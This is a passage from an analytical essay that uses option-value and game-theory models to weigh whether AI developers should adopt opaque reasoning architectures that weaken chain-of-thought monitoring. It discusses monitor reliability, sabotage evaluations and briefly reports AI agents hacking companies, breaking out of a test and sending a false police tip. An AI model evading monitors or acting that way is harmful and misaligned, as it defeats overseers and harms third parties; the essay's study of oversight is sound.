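Neither assumption quite fits opaque architectures. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, reassurance comes from the absence of disasters, and ten years without one provide little evidence about deeply opaque models if nobody is running any. But a developer can settle many of the technical questions, such as whether a probe works, in a laboratory. It doesn't need to convert half its business first, although the learning-by-doing model would imply that it does. It can leave questions about customers and markets until it has reason to think the technical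 answer is good.

Gans also recommends funding a variety of AI architectures, because by the time harm appears, the dominant one may be so far ahead that switching is impractical. A developer that adopts an opaque design could follow this advice by keeping a small team working on legible models. The team would cost money every year but would lower R.

### When expected knowledge favours doing more now

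Step four showed that when people can choose how much of something risky to use, the prospect of better science isn't always a reason to use less. The answer there depended on their attitudes to risk, but even a developer that cares only about average outcomes may have reason to use more of an opaque design now.

Suppose a developer's agents can save memories as internal numbers this year and next, and nobody can delete them. Saving m million memories in a year brings a benefit of 10m − m²/2, so each extra million is worth a little less than the one before. The memories have an even chance of being harmful. If they are, the total harm is the square of the number of millions saved over the two years.

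If the developer won't learn whether the memories are harmful, it should save 3.3 million each year. If it will learn this before next year, it should save 5 million this year, then 10 million if they are harmless and none if they are harmful. Expecting to learn this raises the number saved this year by half, even though the memories are permanent.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) provides a general test that explains this. The test examines how the future effect of doing slightly more today varies with what people will believe. In the example, once there are 5 million memories, saving one more million would add future harm at a rate of 10 if the developer later learns that memories are harmful, and zero if it learns that they are harmless. The average is 5, compared with 7.5 if the developer learned nothing, because it would then go on saving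 memories next year without knowing whether they are harmful. Information therefore makes today's memories less dangerous on average, and the developer should save more of them. In other problems information favours restraint, and in some its effect has no consistent direction.

Irreversibility is still a reason to save less, but only if bad news would make the developer want to delete memories. That would happen if the harm were twice as large. The developer should then save 3.3 million this year, compared with 4.3 million if it could delete them later (treating deletion as negative saving). But 3.3 million is still more than the 2 million it should save if no answer were coming.

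Global warming has much the same structure, since the damage depends on the total stock of greenhouse gases. Many economists had assumed that the prospect of better climate science was a reason to cut emissions more now. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his test can't determine whether they were right. The working-paper version also adapted an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less now if better information is coming than if it isn't. Gollier and colleagues suggest that irreversibility has so little influence here because people are unlikely to regret past emissions enough to want emissions below zero.

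Other economists have tried to establish how common such exceptions are. Freixas and Laffont showed in 1984 that the irreversibility effect holds in a class of problems if the overall payoff has a single peak as today's choice varies. They also gave an example with more than one peak in which the effect fails. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) changed one payoff in that example, and the effect then held even though there was still more than one peak. A single peak is therefore enough for the effect to hold, but not necessary.

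Narain and colleagues argue that the real exceptions are unusual. They identify two: payoffs with several peaks, and people who care much more about steady consumption than about the total. Their claim seems too confident for harm that accumulates. The memories example has a single best choice and adds up benefits and harms over time, yet the prospect of information still makes the irreversible step larger.

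A developer deciding whether to change architecture completely can ignore these exceptions, but they matter to one deciding how many memories its agents can keep, because expecting to know more next year may be a reason to allow more memories now. As in step four, the argument works only if the developer would act on bad news.

### How soon the answer might come

People find it easier to forecast the chance of a result within a year than to name a rate. If that chance is P, the rate is λ = −ln(1 − P). The thresholds below use the same p, h and r as the first table in this section, again with no way to restore legibility once it is lost.

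| Chance of learning the truth within a year | λ | Average wait | g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 9.5 years | 9.8 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 4.5 years | 14.5 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.4 years | 29.5 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 7 months | 47.4 |

This adjustment depends heavily on progress in interpretability, the study of what models compute internally. Overseers of an opaque model would need activation monitors, programs that read the model's internal numbers (activations) as it works. The probes in step two, which are simple activation monitors, did well on a small model, but nobody has published comparable results for a leading model that reasons mainly in activations.

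In its system card for Astra, OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to CoT monitoring, including activation monitoring, but is uncertain whether these efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring as models improve. Tomek Korbak, first author of the joint paper on monitorability and now at OpenAI, said when Astra came out that CoT monitoring still had no good substitute.

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon was more optimistic. In September 2026 he predicted that within a year there would be interpretability-based monitors at least as good as CoT monitors. He thought readable reasoning was a by-product of current training methods and would eventually break down, but stressed that this was not the official view of OpenAI's alignment researchers. Ryan Greenblatt replied that he did not expect strong, working interpretability in less than a year.

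Greenblatt also pointed out that roon's prediction could come true just because the text became less informative. Suppose CoT monitors catch 70% of serious misbehaviour today and activation monitors catch 40%. If the text became so uninformative that CoT monitors caught only 35%, activation monitors would be ahead without having improved. A developer estimating λ needs to know whether people can oversee an opaque design well enough to use it, and comparing the two monitors doesn't establish that.

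Neel Nanda disagreed with roon, even though he works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. He called readable reasoning the best current tool for safety and rejected the idea that it doesn't matter because interpretability will solve the problem. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the reasoning text was too fragile to be the basis of long-term safety, and wanted research on understanding models to go far beyond it. These views are compatible, because someone can doubt that a replacement for readable reasoning will arrive within a year and still think it urgent to build one.

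Overseers would need time to trust even a good activation monitor. Anyone can understand a sentence such as "I am about to cheat" in a model's reasoning, but to trust a program that translates a model's internal numbers, overseers have to know how often it is wrong. To find that out, they would need many cases in which they had learned by some other means what the model was doing. Developers therefore learn that a design is safe more slowly than researchers announce promising tools. Because developers mostly hear either good news or nothing, one that expected working monitors within a year and is still waiting after three should think the design less likely to be safe than it did at the start.

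On present evidence, a 10% chance of a real answer within a year seems easier to defend than 50%, at least for the largest models. The difference can decide the matter. In the running example, internal memories would bring $111 million a year and cause expected extra harm of $90 million a year, and going back would cost $2.5 billion. If the chance that they are unsafe is 5%, the threshold in millions of dollars is

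g* = 90 + 0.05 × 2,500 × λ = 90 + 125λ.

Waiting is better if λ is above 0.17, which means about a 15% chance that the truth becomes known within a year. A developer that puts this chance at 50% has a threshold of $177 million and should wait, while one that puts it at 10% has a threshold of $103 million and should adopt.

On these figures, the developer with less faith in interpretability should adopt the opaque design, even though that looks odd, because waiting brings it too little information to be worth the cost. But it should check whether the figures are consistent with its doubts. The $90 million is based on the assumption that overseers could still avert half of all preventable harm under the opaque design, partly by using probes. A sceptic about interpretability might put that share at 40%. Expected extra harm would then be $130 million a year, more than the design brings in, and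 the developer should wait even if it expects to learn nothing.

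## Step six: allow for rivals, fading legibility and the cost of waiting

So far we have assumed that the developer can keep its legible design for as long as it likes. In practice the option may disappear while the developer waits. Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent, and a rival may adopt an opaque design first. The lapse rate, δ, is the yearly rate of this risk, just as λ is the yearly rate of learning. If δ is 1, there is a 63% chance that the option will be gone within a year. How much this matters depends on the developer's position after the option lapses.

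### If legibility fades anyway

Suppose the text stops telling overseers anything useful. The developer then faces the harm of opaque reasoning whichever design it uses, so it may as well adopt the opaque one and take the gain. It ends up with (g − ph)/r, exactly what it would have had by adopting at the start. Waiting can now end in two ways, with the truth or with a lapse, and is worth

[λ(1 − p)g/r + δ(g − ph)/r] / (r + λ + δ).

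When this equals the value of adopting now, the terms in δ cancel, and g* is still ph(r + λ)/(r + pλ). With step five's numbers (p at 5%, h at 100, r at 0.1 and λ at 0.5), the developer should still give up to 24 a year. Fading shortens the wait, which reduces the losses and gains from waiting by the same proportion.

A higher δ does shrink the advantage of waiting over adopting, which is multiplied by (r + λ)/(r + λ + δ). For a developer with a yearly gain of 10, the advantage falls from 29 to 11 when δ rises from zero to 1.

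This result assumes that a developer that hears bad news can then keep its reasoning legible for good. If the text would go on fading regardless, the news is less useful, and δ works like a higher discount rate:

g* = ph(r + δ + λ)/(r + δ + pλ).

With δ at 1, the threshold is then only 7.1, so the developer should keep making the full sacrifice only if bad news would lead somebody to stop legibility from fading, for instance by holding back models that nobody can monitor.

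This bears on an argument in September between Joshua Achiam of OpenAI and Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation. Achiam said that strategies built on keeping the chain of thought legible were "definitely doomed", because they would fail eventually. Shavit replied that this was no reason to break something useful early, with no long-term replacement ready. Achiam answered that he also thought it a very bad strategy to coordinate everyone around such a brittle technique. Shavit pointed to the research, much of it OpenAI's own, on measuring how far people can rely on the technique.

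Shavit has the stronger argument on whether to discard legibility early. A safeguard that will probably last a year can justify a large sacrifice for that year. Achiam's point has more force against long-term plans, since a company that spent five years' budget on preserving readable text might lose it in the first year. People may also neglect the alternatives while the text still works. If relying on the text halved the rate of learning from 0.5 to 0.25, waiting would be worth 68 instead of 79 to a developer with a gain of 10, before allowing for fading. That risk is a reason to fund research on replacements, which is compatible with Shavit's position.

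### If a rival goes first

A rival's move can leave the developer much worse off. In the harshest case, the rival takes the whole gain and exposes everyone to the harm, so the developer is left with −ph/r. Putting this in place of (g − ph)/r in the value of waiting gives

g* = ph(r + λ)/(r + pλ + δ).

Now δ is in the denominator, and the threshold falls quickly.

| Lapse rate (δ) | Chance of a lapse within a year | g* if legibility fades anyway | g* if a rival takes everything |
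|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 24 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 63% | 24 | 2.7 |

In this example the expected harm is 5 a year, so a developer with no rivals and no hope of learning anything would refuse a design that gained it less than 5. With δ at 1, it should accept one that gains it 3. Suppose the gain is 4. Adopting now is worth (4 − 5)/0.1 = −10, and waiting is worth about −19, because the rival will probably impose the harm anyway. The developer is therefore right to adopt a design that it expects to make it worse off. This is the case whenever δ is greater than (1 − p)λ, or roughly when a rival is likely to move before the developer learns the truth.

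The formula also makes the generous assumption that bad news would stop the rival too. If the rival would go ahead regardless, the threshold at a δ of 1 is about 0.6.

The assumption that a latecomer gets nothing matters even more. Let s be the share of the gain that a developer can still get after a rival has moved. Then

g* = ph(r + λ)/(r + pλ + (1 − s)δ).

This reduces to the threshold for fading legibility when s is 1, and to the threshold for a rival that takes everything when s is 0. A developer that can copy its rival and start earning the full gain six months later has an s of about 0.95, because it loses only six months of income. Its threshold is about 17 even when δ is 1.

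For light looping, s is probably high, because Z.ai added loops to an existing model and two companies announced looped models within three months of Astra's release. It could be lower for internal memories. If customers' agents store years of work in one company's format, a latecomer may never win those customers. So developers have most reason to hurry with the designs that are hardest to undo, which are also the ones where waiting should be most valuable.

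Step five's last example shows how sensitive the decision is. Internal memories would bring in $111 million a year, and a developer with an even chance of learning the truth within a year had a threshold of $177 million, so it should wait. Now add a rival, and assume that a developer that gets beaten faces the same harm and the same cost of going back as everyone else. The threshold in millions of dollars becomes

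177 / (1 + 9.6(1 − s)δ).

If a latecomer gets none of the gain, a 6% chance that a rival will move within a year is enough to make the developer adopt. If a latecomer loses only a tenth of the gain, the chance has to be about 46%.

### Pre-emption and the "suicide region"

Economists call this hurry pre-emption. Suppose two firms could each build the one factory that a town needs. At 20% volatility, a firm with no rival would wait until the factory was worth twice its cost. But if one firm plans to build at that point, the other does better by building slightly earlier, so the first plans to build earlier still. This goes on until being first is worth no more than being second. If the second firm gets nothing, they stop only when the factory is worth what it costs, and competition has eliminated the whole value of waiting. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out this logic for new technologies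 in 1985.

Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that when research is risky enough, two rival firms may both hold back, because each knows that if either starts, it will set off a race. She compared them to marathon runners who pace one another before the sprint.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies pre-emption to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Two players compete to deploy it. It is worth V to whoever deploys first, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. With nothing for second place, the payoffs are

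first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the suicide region.

If I is 10, π is 80% and D is 100, players will race to deploy once V passes 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. At a V of 30, the first player to deploy expects to lose 6 and the second expects to lose 20, so each prefers to go first, though both would be better off if neither deployed. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 62.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5. A worse catastrophe thus widens the range in which players race at an expected loss, without deterring anyone from racing. Tan contrasts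 this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals hurry even more. If a player estimates its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 5, and the lower limit drops from 12.5 to 6.25. If D doubles, the limit drops to zero, so the players most worried about catastrophe race hardest.

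Tan's main remedy is to hold only the deployer liable. A catastrophe would cause the two players a combined loss of 2D, so a planner who cared about both would wait until V reached 62.5. A private penalty of 2D, here 200, would make the first player wait as long. Nobody could collect the penalty after a true catastrophe, so Tan would have the developer deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan admits that no company or country could deposit twice the damage from a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller sums would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, promising second place 40% of V would also raise the lower limit to 62.5.

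The liability formula doesn't quite match the scheme. It charges the penalty only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, while the deposit is forfeit whenever a developer deploys without a certificate. A penalty that is certain can be much smaller. In the example, 40 would do as well as 200, which makes the proposal look more practical than the paper suggests. (Two of the proofs also contain slips in their algebra, though the results survive.)

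A more serious weakness is that players in the model choose only between going first and going second. Somebody always deploys immediately, so holding back can't prevent or even postpone the catastrophe. Tan leaves the value of waiting to later work. In the lapse-rate model, by contrast, holding back does gain time, and doubling h doubles g* at any δ. The threshold falls towards zero regardless of the harm only when a rival is about to move. Tan's cancellation is best read as describing that last moment, which may be why it conflicts with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. They studied players who had not yet started racing and found that restraint could be stable if the danger outweighed the advantage of being first.

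Tan also predicts that "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable accidents, won't slow the race unless they change what the players stand to gain or lose. The Hugging Face attack is a partial test of this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to pace AI so that society could adjust. But the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, so the company was responding partly to harm it had suffered itself, which is the kind of harm Tan would expect to slow a developer down.

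Winner-takes-all is the hardest assumption to accept for the choice of architecture. A developer whose opaque design saves 18% of training compute doesn't leave its rivals with nothing. In Tan's model, there is no pre-emption if second place still gets half or more of the gain.

### What an agreement would be worth

Legible reasoning is partly a public good. A developer that keeps it can debug its models and avoid embarrassing accidents, but much of the protection goes to other people. Even before accounting for rivals, if the developer bears a fifth of the harm and ignores the rest, h falls from 100 to 20 and its threshold from 24 to 4.8.

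Outsiders also need the reasoning text to establish who was responsible. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capabilities must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. Besides cases involving OpenAI, it describes how Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department and how Google's Gemini broke out of a test and hacked several companies. Whether such an act was an error or a plan matters a good deal to a victim or a court, but the developer has little commercial reason to preserve the evidence for them.

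The model can put a value on acting together. Take two identical developers with p at 5%, r at 0.1 and λ at 0.5. The opaque design brings 10 a year to whichever adopts it first, and if it is unsafe, it costs each of them 100 a year. Without an agreement both rush, and each has an even chance of winning. Each can expect half of the gain and all of its own share of the harm, or (5 − 5)/0.1 = 0. If they agree to wait until they know the truth, each can expect

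0.5/0.6 × 0.95 × 5/0.1 = 39.6.

The agreement is therefore worth 79 to the two of them, and more to everyone else they might have harmed.

The agreement needs enforcement, because a developer that breaks it and adopts first gets (10 − 5)/0.1 = 50, which is 10.4 more than it would get by keeping its word. A penalty of 10.4 would remove the temptation if inspectors caught every breach. If they caught half, the penalty would have to be about 21, and if they caught a tenth, 104. Sharing the gain also works, because neither developer would benefit from cheating if the second were sure of just over 10% of the gain.

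An agreement that leaves out some rivals can fail even if its members keep it. Suppose four rivals each move at a rate of 0.25 a year, so that δ is 1, and three of them sign. δ then falls to 0.25, and the threshold rises from 2.7 to 8, assuming latecomers get nothing. A developer with a gain of 10 would still adopt. It should wait only if δ is below 0.175, which means less than about a 16% chance that any rival moves within a year. The remaining rival matters less if it is far behind, because taking its customers is then worth less.

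### Proposals for a shared commitment

Delaney and colleagues likewise argue that everyone might gain if developers kept monitorable designs, but that each developer fears losing to the others. They consider three remedies. If the monitorability tax is small, companies could agree voluntarily to keep such designs. If it is larger, a government could require monitorable reasoning from the most advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. If companies would then move abroad or lose to foreign rivals, governments would need a treaty.

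Nobody knows how large the tax will be. One of the three authors reported an informal survey of technical safety researchers. Their median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time AGI arrived, but they disagreed enormously. He thought an advantage of more than about three times would probably break any agreement. At step three's fourfold yearly growth in effective compute, a threefold advantage would leave a lone legible developer nearly 10 months behind, and a tenfold advantage 20 months behind. Published gains from looping are far smaller, so an agreement should be much easier to reach now than later.

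He also worried that an agreement might backfire. If companies held back for a few years and then all abandoned it at once, they would apply their accumulated computing power to newly permitted designs, and capabilities might jump dangerously. This is a reason to plan how an agreement would end, perhaps by gradually raising a limit on opaque serial depth.

The industry already has a weak norm. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until interpretability can provide similar insight. This norm does little to change δ, because it applies only when the opaque design has no advantage, and in that case developers don't need a norm.

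After the reports about Astra, several people asked for firmer commitments. Tomek Korbak wanted the leading developers to commit jointly never to train a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model. His colleague Micah Carroll thought it was in everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability. Jasmine Wang, another co-author of the 2025 joint paper, called for several labs to commit to avoiding latent reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who led the *AI 2027* scenario, urged Pachocki to take personal responsibility for creating an industry standard, and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

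Pachocki said that he discussed Astra's depth partly to stop "confused reporting" from starting a race. Developers act on what they believe about their rivals, so a false rumour that one has gone fully opaque can raise everyone's δ as much as a true one. A reliable way to correct such rumours would have some value even without an agreement.

Employees have also asked for the means to slow down more generally. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that society "may need the option to buy time". It observes that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The signatories, who include Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Pachocki, are asking for an option in the economic sense, since they want the ability to slow down but haven't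 committed themselves to using it.

### Checking that rivals keep their word

A limit on architecture should be easier to check than a promise to be careful, because a developer can calculate opaque serial depth before training. But companies regard their designs as trade secrets. Redwood Research suggests that outside reviewers could confirm a reported depth without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. It also wants reviews to cover unreleased prototypes, since a developer could otherwise keep its public models legible while using an opaque one in its own research.

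Measuring depth would miss some hidden communication between agents (see step one), so an agreement would need other checks. Reviewers could look for models that had become unusually good at working without written reasoning, though the companies would have to agree on what counted as unusual. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind yet publishes all four indicators it recommends for tracking the problem.

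Reliable checks can also increase risk. In Tan's account, a developer that knows its rivals are years from deploying can relax and concentrate on safety, but if it learns that a rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining these checks with some sharing of the prize, so that coming second is bearable.

Some checking may begin soon. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Once inside the companies, these auditors could also check architecture at little extra cost if their terms allowed it.

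### Competition law

An agreement among American companies also has to comply with the Sherman Act, whose first section bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. An article in Lawfare warns that the features that make a pause credible also make it legally awkward. A credible pause needs several leading developers, the same conditions for all of them, and clear rules for when to stop and restart, so it looks like an agreement between direct competitors about when to bring products to market.

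In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim the slowdown may have harmed paying subscribers.

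Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Others think an exemption is unnecessary. One position that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors is that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

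Even if that is right, legal uncertainty hinders cooperation between companies. Just Security reports that the law isn't clear enough for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems. Another article in Lawfare suggests that similar fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used only released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025.

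A limit on opaque serial depth looks easier to defend in court than an agreement on pace. Companies could still release models whenever they liked and compete on price and capability, and the limit would resemble an ordinary technical safety standard. But it would stop them from using a method that might give customers better or cheaper models, so a court would want evidence that the safety benefit was real. The safest legal route is probably for each company to publish its own limit without bargaining over it, or for a government to impose one. Published limits would lower δ somewhat, because rivals could see them, but a company could withdraw its own at any time.

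### When waiting can't be undone either

The model has treated waiting as reversible by assuming that a developer that waits too long loses only some income. Robert Pindyck dropped this kind of assumption in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). A government deciding whether to limit pollution faces two irreversibilities. Limits make industry sink money into equipment that it can't recover, which is a reason to wait for better science. But without them pollution builds up and may stay for centuries, which is a reason to act early. Irreversible consequences alone therefore don't justify caution, and the government has to compare the two kinds of loss.

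Waiting for safer AI could also cause permanent losses. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is defence against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to secure the most important systems. He expects that people will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents as they act and to protect against dangers such as engineered pathogens.

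The developer can include the expected harm from waiting in g, the yearly gain from adopting. Suppose each year without the opaque design carries a 3% chance of an attack that does permanent damage of 500, and adopting the design removes that risk. The expected loss is 15 a year, which raises g from 10 to 25. That is just above the threshold of 24, so the developer should adopt. If the chance were 2%, g would be only 20 and the developer should still wait.

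That calculation almost certainly overstates the case, because legible models are getting stronger too. If a year's progress removes the 3% chance, and staying legible puts the developer 1.7 months behind, the choice of design accounts for about 2 of the 15. The gain is then 12 a year, and waiting is better by a wide margin. Pachocki's argument concerns smarter models in general, so it supports opaque ones only to the extent that they get defenders to the same strength sooner.

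Defenders also need models they can trust. A system that guards a power grid needs access to it, so an undetected fault in the system could do enormous damage. Pachocki expects AI progress to be limited more and more by how confident developers are in their monitoring. If he is right, a developer that gives up legibility to go faster may find that it can't safely use what it has built. He also doesn't treat defence as a reason to race. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety bars, which auditors or governments could enforce.

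People have also used option value to argue against regulating AI. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, says that a regulator also holds a real option, since it can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more. On this view, a new law should have to justify the loss of that flexibility as well as its direct costs. Rinehart adds that existing law already covers much of what AI does, with more than 500 relevant federal rules, standards and other documents, and that hurried state laws may get things wrong.

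The argument is right that legislatures find it hard to repeal laws once companies have adapted to them, but it covers only one of Pindyck's two irreversibilities. While a legislature waits, developers may make an architectural change that is harder to undo than a statute, and the legislature then loses an option too. Rinehart also writes that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. Legible reasoning is one of the best means of detection available, so his own view gives a reason to protect it early.

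A law can also be temporary. In the example of the two developers, the joint value of waiting until the truth came out was 79. A two-year ban on the opaque design would have a 63% chance of lasting that long. It would be worth about 55, or about 70% of the full benefit, even if the developers started racing the day it ended. The legislature would also be free to decide again when the ban expired.

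## Step seven: write the decision rule and have it checked

Every input in the first six steps is an estimate, and the people who make the estimates may want a particular answer. By the time an opaque model is ready to launch, engineers have spent a year on it and salespeople may have promised it to customers. A small change to p or R could then justify the launch. A developer can guard against this by writing down in advance what it will do and which findings would change that decision, then having an outsider check the rule.

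### Why an option needs conditions

In step four's example, waiting was worth 5.6, but only to a developer that would adopt the design after good news and keep the reasoning legible after bad news.

A developer may say it is keeping its options open when it has in effect imposed a permanent ban or made an empty promise. Suppose it has never said what evidence would be enough to adopt the design. Its safety team can always think of one more test, so it never adopts the design, and waiting is worth zero. Now suppose it has never said what would stop a launch, and it launches at the end of the year regardless. Waiting is then worth 2, because the developer takes the same gamble a year late.

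In a discussion of AI regulation at AI Frontiers, one reader objected that optionality "assumes you'll know when to exercise the option". The objection is fair, and the obvious way to address it is to write a rule for when to exercise the option.

### What the rule should contain

The rule needs a limit on how much legibility the developer will accept losing, measured from a fixed starting point. Opaque serial depth is the obvious measure. Redwood Research suggests reporting it as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both calculated by the same published method, so that outsiders can at least check the open-weight model's figure.

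A limit on depth won't catch everything, since better prediction also helps models reason silently. Redwood Research proposes comparing growth in capability without chain of thought with growth in overall capability. Suppose a 10-point rise on a general index has usually come with a 6-point rise when models answer without reasoning. If a new design gains 10 points overall and 9 without reasoning, its silent ability has grown more than general progress would explain. But this comparison would miss a slow decline in legibility that affects every new model equally. The rule therefore also needs a minimum for the outcome that matters, such as the share of serious sabotage that monitors catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

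Next, the rule should specify what evidence would justify switching. Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The developer first shows that its model has no dangerous capabilities without written reasoning, then shows that a monitor can detect any dangerous capabilities that depend on it. OpenAI's researchers already call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

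OpenAI's system card for Astra gives mixed evidence on both parts. The range of tasks Astra could do without reasoning had "greatly expanded", which weakens the first part. On the second part, a specialised monitor that saw both actions and reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage that researchers had told Astra to attempt. OpenAI's production monitoring did less well and sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that alerts the security team. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text.

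A deeply opaque design would probably fail the first part, because it can do long reasoning without writing it down. Its developer would instead need to show that monitors that read activations and actions catch about as much misbehaviour as text-reading monitors do now, including kinds they were not trained on.

The rule also needs dates for re-estimating p, λ, R and the capability cost. R tends to rise as customers come to depend on a design, while p can rise or fall when researchers report nothing. Redwood Research suggests outside reviews about every six months and whenever a new design greatly increases depth. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends reports every quarter or with each new model. The shorter interval seems better when companies release models a few months apart.

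Finally, the rule should name who decides. The team that built the opaque model shouldn't also run the tests or judge whether the results are good enough. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company's directors must consider only its mission when they make safety and security decisions. That obligation would help here only if OpenAI treated the choice of architecture as a safety decision.

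Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty methods for governing deployed AI, and a second person re-rated seven of them. They disagreed about two, including chain-of-thought monitorability. The difference was only one step on a four-point scale, but one step could decide a launch, so the rule should specify whose judgement counts.

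### Four ways to hold the option

A developer that isn't ready to adopt an opaque design everywhere can do more than simply wait.

| Approach | What it costs | What it teaches | What stays reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay legible | The whole gain from the opaque design | Whatever researchers learn from small models and other companies | Everything except lost time and market position |
| Run a contained trial | Training, security and monitoring | Whether monitors work on a large opaque model | All products, if the containment holds |
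| Deploy where stakes are low | Some extra harm, and the cost of separating uses | Real savings, reliability and customers' reactions | Most things, while customers can still switch back |
| Keep a competitive legible model alongside | A second line of training and testing | How much oversight the opaque design loses | The whole product line, at a lower R |

Researchers usually learn the most about danger for the cost from a contained trial, because they can tell the model to attempt sabotage and see whether monitors notice. Monitoring is a substantial part of that cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing during development.

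Developers learn much less about sabotage from low-stakes deployment. A model that only translates menus has few chances to do serious harm, so a year without incidents is weak evidence of how it would behave with access to a company's servers. Whether a deployment is low-stakes also depends on what the model can access. If customers can connect a translation model to their own tools, the developer no longer controls how much harm it could do.

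Step five's formula gives a budget for keeping a legible model alongside. The expected yearly cost of having to go back is pλR. In the running example of internal memories, p was 5% and R was $2.5 billion. With an even chance of learning the truth within a year (λ ≈ 0.69), a legible model that cut R to $500 million would be worth up to 0.05 × 0.69 × $2,000 million = $69 million a year. The model has to be good enough for customers to accept, so R rises again if the developer stops improving it.

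### A worked case

Fernhill, a fictional developer, spends $800 million a year serving its models. Its engineers have built a looped design that runs all its layers four times for each token. They say it will cut serving costs by 15%, or $120 million a year, mainly because it reaches the same answers with fewer written tokens, which also leaves monitors with less to read.

The engineers compared their design with an ordinary model that nobody had tuned for months, so Fernhill treats 15% as the high estimate. It uses a discount rate of 10% and assumes that it would learn equally fast whether or not it adopted the design. The threshold from step five is then

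g* = B + pλR,

where B, the yearly value of legibility from step two, stands for the expected yearly harm.

| Millions of dollars, except percentages | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving (g), at 5%, 10% and 15% | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Preventable harm a year (H) | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Extra share averted with the legible design (m₁ − m₀) | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Value of better investigations (I) | 1 | 5 | 20 |
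| Yearly value of legibility (B) | 6 | 65 | 220 |
| Chance the design is unsafe (p) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of learning the truth within a year | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Reversal cost (R) | 150 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Threshold (g*) | 8 | 93 | 542 |
| Saving minus threshold | +32 | −13 | −422 |

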